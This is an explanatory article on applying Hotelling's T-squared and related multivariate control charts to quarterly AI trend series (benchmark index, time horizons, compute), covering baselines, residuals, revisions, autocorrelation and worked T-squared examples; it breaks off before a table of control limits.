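# Hotelling's T-squared and Multivariate CUSUM and EWMA Charts for Monitoring Several AI Trends at Once

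## What a control chart does and why several series may need one alarm

Hotelling's T-squared chart, the multivariate cumulative sum (MCUSUM) chart and the multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA) chart are statistical methods for monitoring several related measurements at once. They come from industrial quality control, where a factory might track the length, weight and hardness of every part it makes. Each chart reduces the measurements to one number per observation and raises an alarm when that number passes a limit fixed in advance.

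The arithmetic works for any group of series with an expected behaviour. In AI, scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the computing power that goes into models and the length of task a model can finish on its own have risen along fairly regular trends. Every few months, people argue about whether one of those trends has changed. To use a control chart, the observer must decide beforehand how large a departure has to be to count as more than noise.

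### A chart for one series

Walter Shewhart drew up the first control chart for an AT&T production facility in 1924, as Chang and Ghafariasl recount in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025). Shewhart separated the variation always present in any process (common causes) from the variation that comes from a particular disturbance (special causes). People use the chart to guess which kind they are seeing.

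Suppose a baseline trend fitted to past data predicts that a benchmark index will be 150 this quarter, and the best model scores 153. The residual, which is the observed value minus the trend's prediction for that date, is 3 points. Whether 3 points is a lot depends on how widely the residuals usually scatter. Their variance is the average squared distance from their mean, and their standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, this quarter's standardised residual is 3 divided by 1.5, or 2.

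The observer plots that number against time and compares it with a control limit, the value a charted statistic must exceed to raise an alarm. IEEE's *Control charts* describes the classic layout, which has a centre line at the process average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. A standardised residual of 2 lies inside those limits. A score of 155 would give a residual of 3.3 and raise an alarm.

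Control charting has two stages because the trend and the standard deviation must be estimated before new data can be tested against them. In the baseline period, the observer uses past data to fit the trend and measure the scatter around it. In the monitoring period, the observer tests each new observation against that baseline. Quality engineers call these stages Phase I and Phase II. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, point out that Phase I also requires asking whether the past data came from a stable process. If the baseline already contains a change of trend, a later change of the same kind will look ordinary.

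A process is in control while it behaves as it did in the baseline period, so any alarm during that time is false. An AI benchmark index that climbs steeply is in control if it climbs at exactly its baseline rate, even if that rate is worrying.

An alarm does not prove that the process has changed. Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts* advises treating a point outside the limits as a sign that the process is probably out of control, and looking for the cause. A process can also change while every point stays within the limits, as when 25 points in a row sit above the centre line and the next five sit below it.

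### How long until a false alarm

The false alarm rate is the probability that an in-control process raises an alarm at a given observation. The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of observations until an alarm. A good chart has a long ARL while the process is in control and a short one after a real change. If every observation has the same probability α of a false alarm, regardless of earlier observations, the in-control ARL is 1/α. In the standard example in *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, three-sigma limits on normally distributed data give an α of 0.27% and so an in-control ARL of about 370.

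That formula assumes that observations are independent over time. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, proved a weaker bound that holds however the observations depend on one another. If the true false alarm rate at each observation is at most α, the in-control ARL is at least (1 + 1/α)/2. For α = 0.5%, this guarantees an ARL of about 100 observations, compared with 200 under independence.

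Multivariate charts are usually set to an in-control ARL of 200. *A Performance Analysis of Multivariate Control Charts* used that value for all four charts it compared, and Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, designs an MCUSUM example with an ARL of about 200. Collecting 200 observations takes a little over eight days on a production line measured hourly, but 50 years with quarterly data.

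An observer of AI who copies the customary setting therefore accepts, probably without noticing, one false alarm per half-century on average, and this setting makes detection slow. The figures below are illustrative calculations for a single chart of independent, normally distributed residuals whose standard deviation is known exactly. The last column is for a series that jumps two standard deviations above its trend and stays there.

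| False alarm rate per quarter | Limit, in standard deviations | In-control ARL | Chance of a false alarm within 5 years | Mean quarters to catch the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | ±3.00 | 93 years | 5% | 6.3 |
| 0.5% | ±2.81 | 50 years | 10% | 4.8 |
| 1% | ±2.58 | 25 years | 18% | 3.5 |
| 2.5% | ±2.24 | 10 years | 40% | 2.5 |
| 5% | ±1.96 | 5 years | 64% | 1.9 |

The best row depends on what happens after an alarm. If somebody spends an afternoon checking whether a benchmark has changed its scoring, a false alarm every five or ten years does less harm than waiting more than a year to notice a real jump. If an alarm sets off a public warning or a regulatory step, the upper rows look better. The fourth column matters here because the ARL is only an average. Even at the 50-year setting, about one in ten observers would see a false alarm in the first five years.

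Charts will perform worse on real series than in the table. Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*, warn that charts designed for independent observations can give many false alarms when each observation resembles the one before, as is usual in economic and technical series. The table also assumes a known standard deviation, which in practice has to be estimated. Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as the standard guideline for setting up a chart, which would take 25 years or more of quarterly data. According to *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026), limits estimated from a baseline sample can make an early false alarm more likely even when the average run length increases.

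### Three charts at once

The observer now follows three series: a benchmark index, the logarithm of the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) and the logarithm of computing power. The residuals of all three are standardised, and the baseline is 12 quarters long. These numbers are also illustrative.

One option is to give each of the three series its own chart with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. If the residuals are independent, the probability that at least one chart raises a false alarm in a given quarter is 1 − 0.995³, or 1.49%. The in-control ARL falls from 200 quarters for a single chart to 67 for the set, just under 17 years. The online textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives the general formula for p charts, 1 − (1 − α)^p, and the usual remedy, which is to widen each chart's limits until the combined rate returns to its target. For three independent series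 and a combined rate of 0.5%, each limit moves from 2.81 to about 3.14 standard deviations.

But AI series are unlikely to be independent. A burst of computing power tends to show up in benchmark scores, and a model that scores well on benchmarks tends to manage longer tasks. The covariance of two series measures this: it is the average product of their distances from their own means, positive when they tend to be high together and low together. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The covariance matrix is the table of all the variances and covariances. In the example every pair has a correlation of 0.6, and because the residuals are standardised, every variance is 1:

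| | Benchmark index | Log time horizon | Log compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark index** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Log time horizon** | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Log compute** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

With these correlations, the three charts' false alarms partly coincide, and the combined rate falls from 1.49% to about 1.3%. If the series were perfectly correlated, the rate would be 0.5%, because all three charts would signal together. The combined rate depends on the correlations, which the separate charts don't show. But an error this small would hardly justify a new kind of chart, and someone who knows the correlations can correct for it. Bersimis and colleagues cite a proposal by Hayter and Tsui for separate charts with exact simultaneous limits.

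### The rectangle and the ellipse

A more serious failing of separate charts is that they can miss an unusual combination of values when each value is within its own limits. If we ignore time and plot each quarter as a point, with the benchmark residual on the horizontal axis and the compute residual on the vertical axis, two separate charts with limits at ±2.81 pass any point inside a square. The two residuals tend to rise and fall together, so the in-control points form a narrow oval cloud that slants from the lower left of the square towards the upper right.

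Suppose the benchmark index is 1.8 standard deviations above trend while compute is 1.8 below. A residual at least that far from zero occurs in about one quarter in 14. But if the two standardised residuals have a correlation of 0.6, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.89. The gap of 3.6 is therefore four standard deviations, and an in-control process would produce one at least that wide in only about six quarters in 100,000. If both residuals had been 1.8 above trend, the pair would have been unexceptional. The gap means that models have become much better on less computing power than the trend predicted, which an observer of AI would want to know, but neither chart signals it.

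A joint chart replaces the rectangle with an ellipse that follows the shape of the cloud of points. T-squared is a point's squared distance from the centre, measured so that all points on the edge of any one such ellipse are the same distance away.

The idea goes back to the testing of bombsights. The statistician Harold Hotelling developed control charts for multivariate data as a founding member of the Statistical Research Group, which worked for the American armed forces at Columbia University from 1942 to 1945, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hotelling, Harold*. The work appeared in print in 1947. A later paper by Hotelling, *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion*, explains the reasoning. Each test bomb had a range error, along the aircraft's line of flight, and a deflection error, at right angles to it. Deciding which bombs were defective required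 a boundary around the target. Deflection errors were usually larger, since a pilot cannot easily correct a course too far to the left or right in the last few seconds. The two errors also seemed slightly correlated, so normal bombs fell in an ellipse rather than a circle.

Hotelling argued for an elliptical boundary because an ellipse containing 99% of normal bombs is smaller than a circle containing the same share. It is smaller because it covers the places where normal bombs fall most densely. Nobody knows in advance where abnormal bombs will land, but if they scatter widely, more of them will fall inside the larger region and be wrongly passed as normal. Likewise, for the two AI series, an ellipse with the same combined false alarm rate as the pair of separate charts (0.94%, at a correlation of 0.6) covers about a quarter less area than the square formed by the charts' limits. Hotelling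 noted that the ellipse's advantage holds for a very wide class of abnormalities but not for all of them.

*Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example with 20 groups of four observations on two strongly correlated quality characteristics. Groups 10 and 20 exceed the limit on the T-squared chart. Separate charts of the two characteristics give no alarm, because in both groups each value is ordinary on its own and only the combination is unusual.

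### What separate charts do better

Bersimis and colleagues list four conditions that the statistician J. Edward Jackson set for any multivariate procedure. It must show whether the process is in control, have a specified overall probability of a false alarm, and take the relationships among the variables into account. When the process is out of control, it must also show what the problem is.

Joint charts are designed for the middle two conditions and are weak on the last. A T-squared value of 16 means that something about the three series is unusual, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a jump in benchmark scores or a shortfall in computing power. With a chart of the benchmark index alone, readers can see immediately whether scores have jumped, in units they already use. Such a chart also needs no covariance matrix, which is an advantage when only 12 quarters of data are available to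 estimate one.

Separate charts can also be better at detecting changes. In *The use of principal components and univariate charts to control multivariate processes*, Machado and Costa found that separate charts of the original variables performed better overall than a joint chart when the variables were positively correlated, as they are in the AI example. The geometry makes this plausible. If the benchmark residual is 2.9 and the compute residual 2.2, the benchmark chart raises an alarm, but the point still lies inside the ellipse with the same combined false alarm rate, because the correlation makes high values of both likely to occur together. A general acceleration of AI would presumably push all the series up together, along the ellipse's long axis, where a joint chart is least sensitive. The joint chart's advantage is greatest when the series diverge.

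In the bombsight work, Hotelling recommended both separate charts for range and deflection and an overall measure that combined them. The limits on some of the combined charts were first based on a large-sample approximation. When Hotelling later derived the exact distribution, the error in those limits turned out to be appreciable, even though the baseline sample had supplied 256 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent observations) for estimating the covariance matrix.

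## Turning AI trend series into residuals that can be charted

The running example uses three standardised residuals per quarter, but real AI data are scores for individual models, released on irregular dates, measured in unrelated units and often corrected later. To turn these data into residuals, the observer chooses the three series, puts each on a scale where its trend is roughly straight, moves them onto a common calendar, fits a baseline trend, subtracts it and checks whether the remainder looks like noise. Any of these steps can cause a false alarm or hide a real one.

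### What the three series measure

A single benchmark makes a poor series because it soon stops distinguishing between models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that models now go quickly from the bottom of a test to the top, and that a test cannot separate a good model from a much better one if both score 100%. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026.

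The second series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR runs each model on a set of software tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

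Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. Both sides are zero when p is one half, so the logarithm of the horizon is α/β. A two-hour horizon measures human time, not the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026. They warned in the title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

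The computing power series could track either training compute per model or quarterly chip sales. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it can be matched to that model's benchmark score in the first series. But companies often don't disclose it, so the observer depends on outside estimates, and there is a new value only when a model is released. Chip sales have a value every quarter. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023.

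Chip sales suit a quarterly chart better, but they cover the whole industry, including chips used only to serve users, and an unknown time passes before a chip sold this quarter contributes to a new model. Their correlation with the other two series in the same quarter may well be lower than the example's 0.6. The drawback of training compute is that two of the three residuals depend on a single release if one unusual model supplies both the compute value and the benchmark record.

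### Scales that make the trends straight

The ECI needs no transformation. Since September 2024 its frontier, meaning the succession of record scores, has risen by about 14 points a year in something close to a straight line. Horizons and computing power grow by multiplication instead, and logarithms straighten them. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D days, then after t days

log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + t/D

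which is a line with slope 1/D. In base 2, a residual of 1 means that the horizon is twice what the trend predicted, and a residual of −1 means half.

Even when a trend is a straight line, equal distances along it may not mean equal progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI has no equivalent of a degree Celsius, a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found evidence of this for the time horizon when they re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve shared by all models, and the curve came out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning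 that tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This affects any baseline that reaches back to early 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes on METR's tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, has a horizon of about an hour. Much of that increase was across the flat stretch, so some of it took little improvement in the models. A line fitted through it will be too steep for later quarters, and equal progress in those quarters will fall below the line.

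The same re-analysis also estimates each model's ability, the α in the curve above, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates were almost identical to METR's log horizons, which their corrected horizons matched less closely. An observer who keeps METR's log scale is therefore probably charting a reasonable measure of ability, though calling it a time horizon is slightly inaccurate.

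### A common calendar

Companies release models at irregular times, but the chart needs one value per series per quarter. One solution is to use the highest score achieved by the end of each quarter. The table lists these scores for the ECI and compares them with the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to the record-setting models since September 2024.

| End of quarter | Highest ECI score so far | Epoch's trend on that date | Residual |
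|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 136.64 | 138.00 | −1.36 |
| December 2024 | 142.67 | 141.56 | +1.11 |
| March 2025 | 144.63 | 145.07 | −0.44 |
| June 2025 | 147.51 | 148.60 | −1.09 |
| September 2025 | 150.00 | 152.17 | −2.17 |
| December 2025 | 155.07 | 155.74 | −0.67 |
| March 2026 | 158.55 | 159.23 | −0.68 |
| June 2026 | 162.48 | 162.77 | −0.29 |

Seven of the eight residuals are negative because Epoch fitted its line to scores on the days records were set. Between records, the best score stays the same while the line rises by about 3.5 points a quarter, so the negative residuals are not evidence of a slowdown. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the line on its release day in June 2026. By the end of August, no model in Epoch's data had beaten it, and its score was 2.7 points below the line.

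The solution is to fit the baseline to the same quarter-end values that the chart will use. A least-squares line through the eight scores in the table rises by 14.0 points a year, almost the same slope as Epoch's line, but it lies lower. Its residuals run from −1.4 to +1.7 and average zero.

An alternative is to use the best model released within each quarter. This gives a new value every time, but the value can fall, as it had in the summer of 2026 by the date of Epoch's data. Interpolating between releases produces a smooth series but requires the next release, which an observer doesn't yet have during monitoring.

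The three series also have different gaps. METR does not measure every model, and a measurement takes at least one to two weeks and sometimes much longer. GPT-5.5 Pro set the ECI record in April 2026, yet METR listed GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. If an observer carries the last horizon forward in such a quarter, the log-horizon residual will fall while the ECI residual rises. A joint chart is designed to signal on this kind of divergence, even when a missing measurement causes it.

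### Fitting the baseline and subtracting it

For each series, the observer fits a line, a + bt, by least squares to the m quarters of the baseline period and subtracts it from the series to get the residuals. To find the standard deviation for standardising them, the observer divides the sum of the squared baseline residuals by m − 2, because the fit estimates two parameters, and takes the square root.

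Choosing the quarters is harder than the arithmetic, because the residual depends on them as much as on the model. Epoch AI published two lines for the ECI. The first follows the record-setting models without extended reasoning from 2023 to early 2025 and rises by about 6 points a year. The second follows reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and rises by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports this acceleration. Here are four models measured against both lines, with the first line extended past its last data point where necessary.

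| Model | ECI score | Residual from the 6-point line | Residual from the 14-point line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137.6 | +2.1 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 150.3 | +10.9 | −2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | +18.8 | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 174 | +27.6 | +6.1 |

GPT-5 Pro is far above expectation by the baseline in the left column, but by the baseline in the right column it has the lowest residual of any record-setting model of its period. Both residuals are valid. The left column compares progress with the trend before reasoning models, and the right column compares it with the trend since. An observer who wants to detect a further change needs the right column, because the left one would raise an alarm every quarter.

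But the right column is based on little data. The third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2026 is only ten quarters, so even the running example's short baseline of 12 would include quarters from the earlier period. A single line fitted to both periods is too steep for the first and too shallow for the second, so the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, and future values will rise steadily further above the line. Chip sales have the same problem, since a line fitted to the sixfold growth of 2023 would overpredict the following year by about 1.3 doublings.

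The observer also has to choose the shape of the trend. METR reported that an exponential fitted horizons up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. With the newer data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable curves fit equally well and agree about the past, but disagree strongly about the future. This is a problem for a control chart, which monitors values that come after the baseline data. A residual large enough for an alarm under a straight line might be close to zero under a curve that bends upwards, and the observer cannot tell from the baseline data which is right. The observer can choose the period and the shape before looking at the new values, write down the reasons, and report whether an alarm still occurs under the main alternatives.

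### Measurement error

The 13 record scores used to fit the 14-point line scatter around it with a standard deviation of only 1.16 points. Claude Fable 5.2 is 6.1 points above the line, which is more than five of these standard deviations, so any ordinary control chart would signal.

Epoch AI's own 90% prediction interval for 12 November 2026 runs from 164.5 to 174.05. The score of 174 lies just inside it.

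The two verdicts differ because the ECI scores are estimates. Epoch recalculated the index on 500 resampled versions of the data and refitted the trend each time, so its interval includes the uncertainty of the scores and the slope as well as the scatter around the line. An interval based only on the scatter of the central scores would be about 2.5 points either side for a new model on that date, even with the usual allowance for extrapolation. The 90% interval for a single score has also widened, from 2.8 points for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, so a standard deviation taken from early quarters is too small for late ones. The value of 174 also comes from a later edition of the index than the line does, so it is safest to download the whole index again and refit the trend before calling the residual a surprise.

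Scores with intervals several points wide can lie this close to a line, probably because they share much of their error. If the resampled data stretch the top of the scale, the scores of all recent models rise together, and the line moves with them.

Time horizons are much less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the log scale, that interval is 3.6 doublings wide, or nearly 16 months of progress if horizons double every 131 days, as METR's estimates since 2023 imply. The model succeeded at most of the available tasks, and too few of them were long enough to show its limit. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The November figure of about a working week comes from a suite with longer tasks, according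 to Faisal, so the notice does not apply to it directly. But the notice does mean that the link between the last values on the old suite and the first on the new one is weak.

Not all of this error affects the chart. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the human completion times. METR had treated these times as exact, although many rest on a few attempts or an expert's guess. Including that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

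Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 leaves the residuals unchanged, because it adds 1.2 to every base-2 logarithm and to the fitted line, and the subtraction removes it. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by between 28% and 47%, depending on the model. After the common part cancels, at most 0.2 of a doubling is left, or about a month of progress. Errors do more harm when they affect some dates more than others. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would distort the slope, but this could not be tested with the public data.

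### Revisions

In early 2026 METR replaced its first set of horizon estimates, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31, though METR had timed humans on only five of those. The changes did not fall evenly:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change in doublings |
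|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |

Most new estimates were inside the old confidence intervals, and METR considers the new suite better. But the change causes a problem for charting because estimates for early models moved down and those for later models moved up, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. If an observer fitted a baseline to version 1.0 and then compared values from version 1.1 with it, the residuals would drift upwards by almost 0.6 of a doubling a year, even with no change in AI. Cumulative charts are designed to detect small, persistent shifts of this kind. Adding a constant to join the two versions would not fix the problem, because the required constant varies from −1.24 to +0.63.

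Smaller corrections can also change the trend's slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. Fixing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and those of earlier models by less. In Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis, the large changes were instead to models with short horizons, and some estimates between 2 and 15 minutes moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

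Whenever a source revises its series, the observer should download the entire history and refit the baseline before testing another quarter. Keeping a dated copy of every version makes it possible to tell later whether an alarm came from a new model or from revised estimates for old ones.

### Residuals that resemble their neighbours

The resulting residuals should look like independent noise around zero, but each will probably resemble the one before. A record stays in place until another model beats it, so part of one quarter's residual carries over into the next. Neighbouring models are tested on the same tasks and share the same measurement errors. Successive models may also have been trained in the same data centres with the same methods. And if the true trend curves, a straight baseline leaves long runs of residuals on one side of zero.

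The sampling interval affects how many of the charted values are new. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new ECI record appeared in every quarter but in only 13 of the 22 months, so nine of the values on a monthly chart would have repeated the previous month's.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between neighbouring values of one series. For the 13 record-setting ECI scores, taken in order of release, the residuals from Epoch's line have an autocorrelation of 0.02. The data cannot rule out either independence or a dependence strong enough to matter, because with 13 points the estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.3. Fitting a line also lowers the estimate, so a true autocorrelation of 0.5 would typically show up as 0.2 or less.

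To illustrate the effect, suppose the quarterly residuals have a true autocorrelation of 0.5 from one quarter to the next, falling to 0.25 at two quarters, 0.125 at three, and so on. The calculations are for a single chart with limits at ±2.81, which should give a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

If the observer knows the true standard deviation, the false alarm rate stays at 0.5% in any given quarter, but false alarms cluster. After one false alarm, the chance of another on the same side in the next quarter is about 8%, so two successive alarms are not independent confirmation.

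In practice the standard deviation is estimated from the baseline. Twelve autocorrelated residuals scatter less around their own fitted line than the process does in the long run, so the estimated variance averages 73% of the true variance. Limits set at ±2.81 estimated standard deviations are therefore at about ±2.4 true standard deviations, which raises the false alarm rate to 1.7%.

Autocorrelation causes more false alarms in charts that combine several quarters. If the residuals were independent, their errors would largely cancel in a yearly average. With an autocorrelation of 0.5 they cancel less, and the average of four quarters has a standard deviation 1.44 times as large as independence implies. A chart designed to give false alarms 0.5% of the time then gives them 5% of the time. Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner's warning that dependent observations cause many false alarms applies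 especially to methods that accumulate or smooth data.

### Charting forecast errors

The usual remedy is to predict each quarter's residuals from the previous quarter's and to chart the prediction errors. For several series at once, the standard tool is a vector autoregression. In its simplest form it is

rₜ = A rₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where rₜ is the vector of this quarter's residuals and A is a table of coefficients. Each row of A gives the weights for predicting one series from last quarter's values of all of them, so that a compute residual in spring can help to predict a benchmark residual in summer. If the model is right, the one-step forecast errors εₜ are independent over time, and a chart designed for independent data works on them.

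With three series, A has nine coefficients, and the covariance matrix of the errors has six distinct entries (three variances and three covariances). The three baseline lines each have an intercept and a slope, which brings the total to 21 parameters. Twelve quarters of three series contain 36 numbers, and the first quarter has no earlier quarter from which to predict it. Using the previous two quarters for prediction instead of one would add nine more coefficients.

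The coefficients from such a fit are too imprecise to be much use. If each series had a true autocorrelation of 0.5, and the three had the example's correlations of 0.6, each coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.35, so a true value of 0.5 could easily be estimated as 0 or 1. The errors in A then carry into the forecasts and increase the variance of the next forecast error by roughly 3/11, or 27%. Unless the control limits allow for this increase, it will cause new false alarms, even though the fit was meant to remove those caused by autocorrelation.

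Charting forecast errors also makes lasting changes harder to detect, even when A is known exactly. Suppose a series with an autocorrelation of 0.5 jumps two standard deviations above its trend and stays there. The whole jump appears in the first quarter's forecast error, but later forecasts include half of it, so only the other half appears in later errors. With limits at ±2.81, the chance of an alarm is about 31% in the first quarter and 5% in each later one.

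For a series this short, it seems better to give up estimating A. The observer can assume one autocorrelation φ for all three series, replace each standardised residual by

(rₜ − φ rₜ₋₁) / √(1 − φ²)

and repeat the calculation with φ at 0, 0.3 and 0.5. This costs no parameters, and if the assumption holds, it leaves the correlations between the series at 0.6. A benchmark residual of 2.9 that follows one of 2.0 gives 2.9, 2.4 and 2.2, and so raises an alarm only if the quarters are independent. The same 2.9 after a residual of zero gives 2.9, 3.0 and 3.3, and the alarm stands in all three cases.

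## Hotelling's T-squared: combining one period's residuals

On a chart for one series, comparing the squared standardised residual, x²/s², with 2.81², or 7.88, gives the same alarms as limits at ±2.81 and loses only the sign. T² extends this squared version to several series. The observer writes the quarter's residuals as a column, x, and calculates

T² = x′S⁻¹x

where S is the covariance matrix, S⁻¹ is its inverse and x′ is the same column written as a row. With one series, S is the variance s², its inverse is 1/s², and the formula becomes x²/s² again. Hotelling introduced this generalisation of Student's t, the standard test of a single mean, in 1931, well before the bombsight work.

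T² is zero when every series is exactly on trend and positive otherwise. Hotelling stressed that it stays the same under any linear transformation of the variables, such as a change of units. The observer therefore gets the same T² with logarithms in base 2 or base 10. Replacing the residuals for the benchmark and for compute with their sum and difference doesn't change it either.

### What the inverse matrix does

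If the series are uncorrelated, the inverse has one over each variance on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and T² is simply the sum of the squared standardised residuals. Correlations change both parts of the matrix. Bubeliny (2010), in *Hotelling's test for highly correlated data*, gives the inverse for p standardised series that all have the same correlation ρ with one another. Every diagonal entry is

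(1 + (p − 2)ρ) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + (p − 1)ρ))

and every other entry is −ρ over the same denominator. For the running example, with p = 3 and ρ = 0.6, the denominator is 0.88 and the inverse is:

| | Benchmark index | Log time horizon | Log compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark index** | 1.82 | −0.68 | −0.68 |
| **Log time horizon** | −0.68 | 1.82 | −0.68 |
| **Log compute** | −0.68 | −0.68 | 1.82 |

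If b, h and k are the benchmark, horizon and compute residuals, multiplying out gives

T² = [1.6(b² + h² + k²) − 1.2(bh + bk + hk)] / 0.88

The diagonal entry of 1.82 is 1/0.55, where 0.55 is the variance left in one residual after the best linear prediction of it from the other two. The benchmark residual has a standard deviation of 1 on its own but only 0.74 once the horizon and compute residuals are known. Suppose the benchmark residual is 2.7 while the other two series are exactly on trend. The benchmark's own chart gives no alarm, because 2.7 is below the limit of 2.81. But the value predicted from the other two residuals is about zero, and 2.7 is 3.6 times the smaller standard deviation. T² is therefore 13.3, which is high enough to trigger an alarm on the joint chart.

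The negative entries off the diagonal multiply the products bh, bk and hk. Two residuals with the same sign have a positive product, which lowers T², while two with opposite signs raise it.

### Two quarters with residuals of the same size

We assume for now that the covariance matrix is known exactly. With three series and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the control limit for T² is 12.84.

In the first quarter all three residuals are +1.5. The sum of their squares is 6.75, and so is the sum of the three products, so

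T² = (1.6 × 6.75 − 1.2 × 6.75) / 0.88 = 3.07

This is far below the limit. An in-control process would exceed 3.07 in about 38% of quarters.

In the second quarter the benchmark and horizon residuals are again +1.5, but the compute residual is −1.5. The squares still add up to 6.75. One product is now positive and two are negative, so their sum is −2.25, and

T² = (1.6 × 6.75 + 1.2 × 2.25) / 0.88 = 15.34

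The chart raises an alarm. An in-control process would produce a T² this large about once in 650 quarters. But each residual is the same size in both quarters, and none would have come close to the limits on its own chart. If the series had been independent, T² would have been 6.75 in both quarters, with no alarm in either.

The difference is easier to see when T² is split into a shared part and a disagreement part. For equally correlated series, with x̄ as the average of the three residuals,

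T² = 3x̄² / 2.2 + [(b − x̄)² + (h − x̄)² + (k − x̄)²] / 0.4

The first term measures how far the group as a whole is from trend, and the second measures how far its members are from one another. With a correlation of 0.6, the three often rise and fall together and seldom separate, so the formula divides the disagreement part by a number 5.5 times smaller than the one it uses for the shared part. In the first quarter, x̄ is 1.5 and the second term is zero. In the second quarter, x̄ is only 0.5, but the second term contributes 15 of the T-squared value of 15.34.

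The points with T² = 12.84 form an ellipsoid shaped like a rugby ball. It extends 5.3 units from the centre along the line where all three residuals are equal, and 2.3 units in any direction perpendicular to that line. Hotelling described a change of axes that turns such an ellipsoid into a sphere, and T² is the ordinary squared distance from the centre after that change.

This shape also makes the joint chart miss some changes that separate charts would detect. If all three residuals are +3, T² is 12.27 and the joint chart gives no alarm, although each of three separate charts with limits at ±2.81 would give one. (Those three charts together have a false alarm rate of about 1.3%, so the comparison is not quite fair.) Nascimento, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*, call an alarm like this "absorbed", because the residuals fit the usual dependence between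 the variables closely enough that the joint chart gives no alarm. They call an alarm "joint-only" if no separate chart gives one, as with (1.5, 1.5, −1.5). They proved that after any lasting change the joint chart is at least as fast on average as the separate charts if and only if joint-only alarms are at least as probable as absorbed ones.

### Which control limit to use

The limit of 12.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. It is correct when the observer knows the true means and covariance matrix. In practice the observer estimates both from the baseline. Bersimis and colleagues give two limits for that case, one for new observations and one for the baseline observations. Here m is the number of baseline observations and α is the false alarm rate. The last column uses the example's p = 3, m = 12 and α =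 0.5%.

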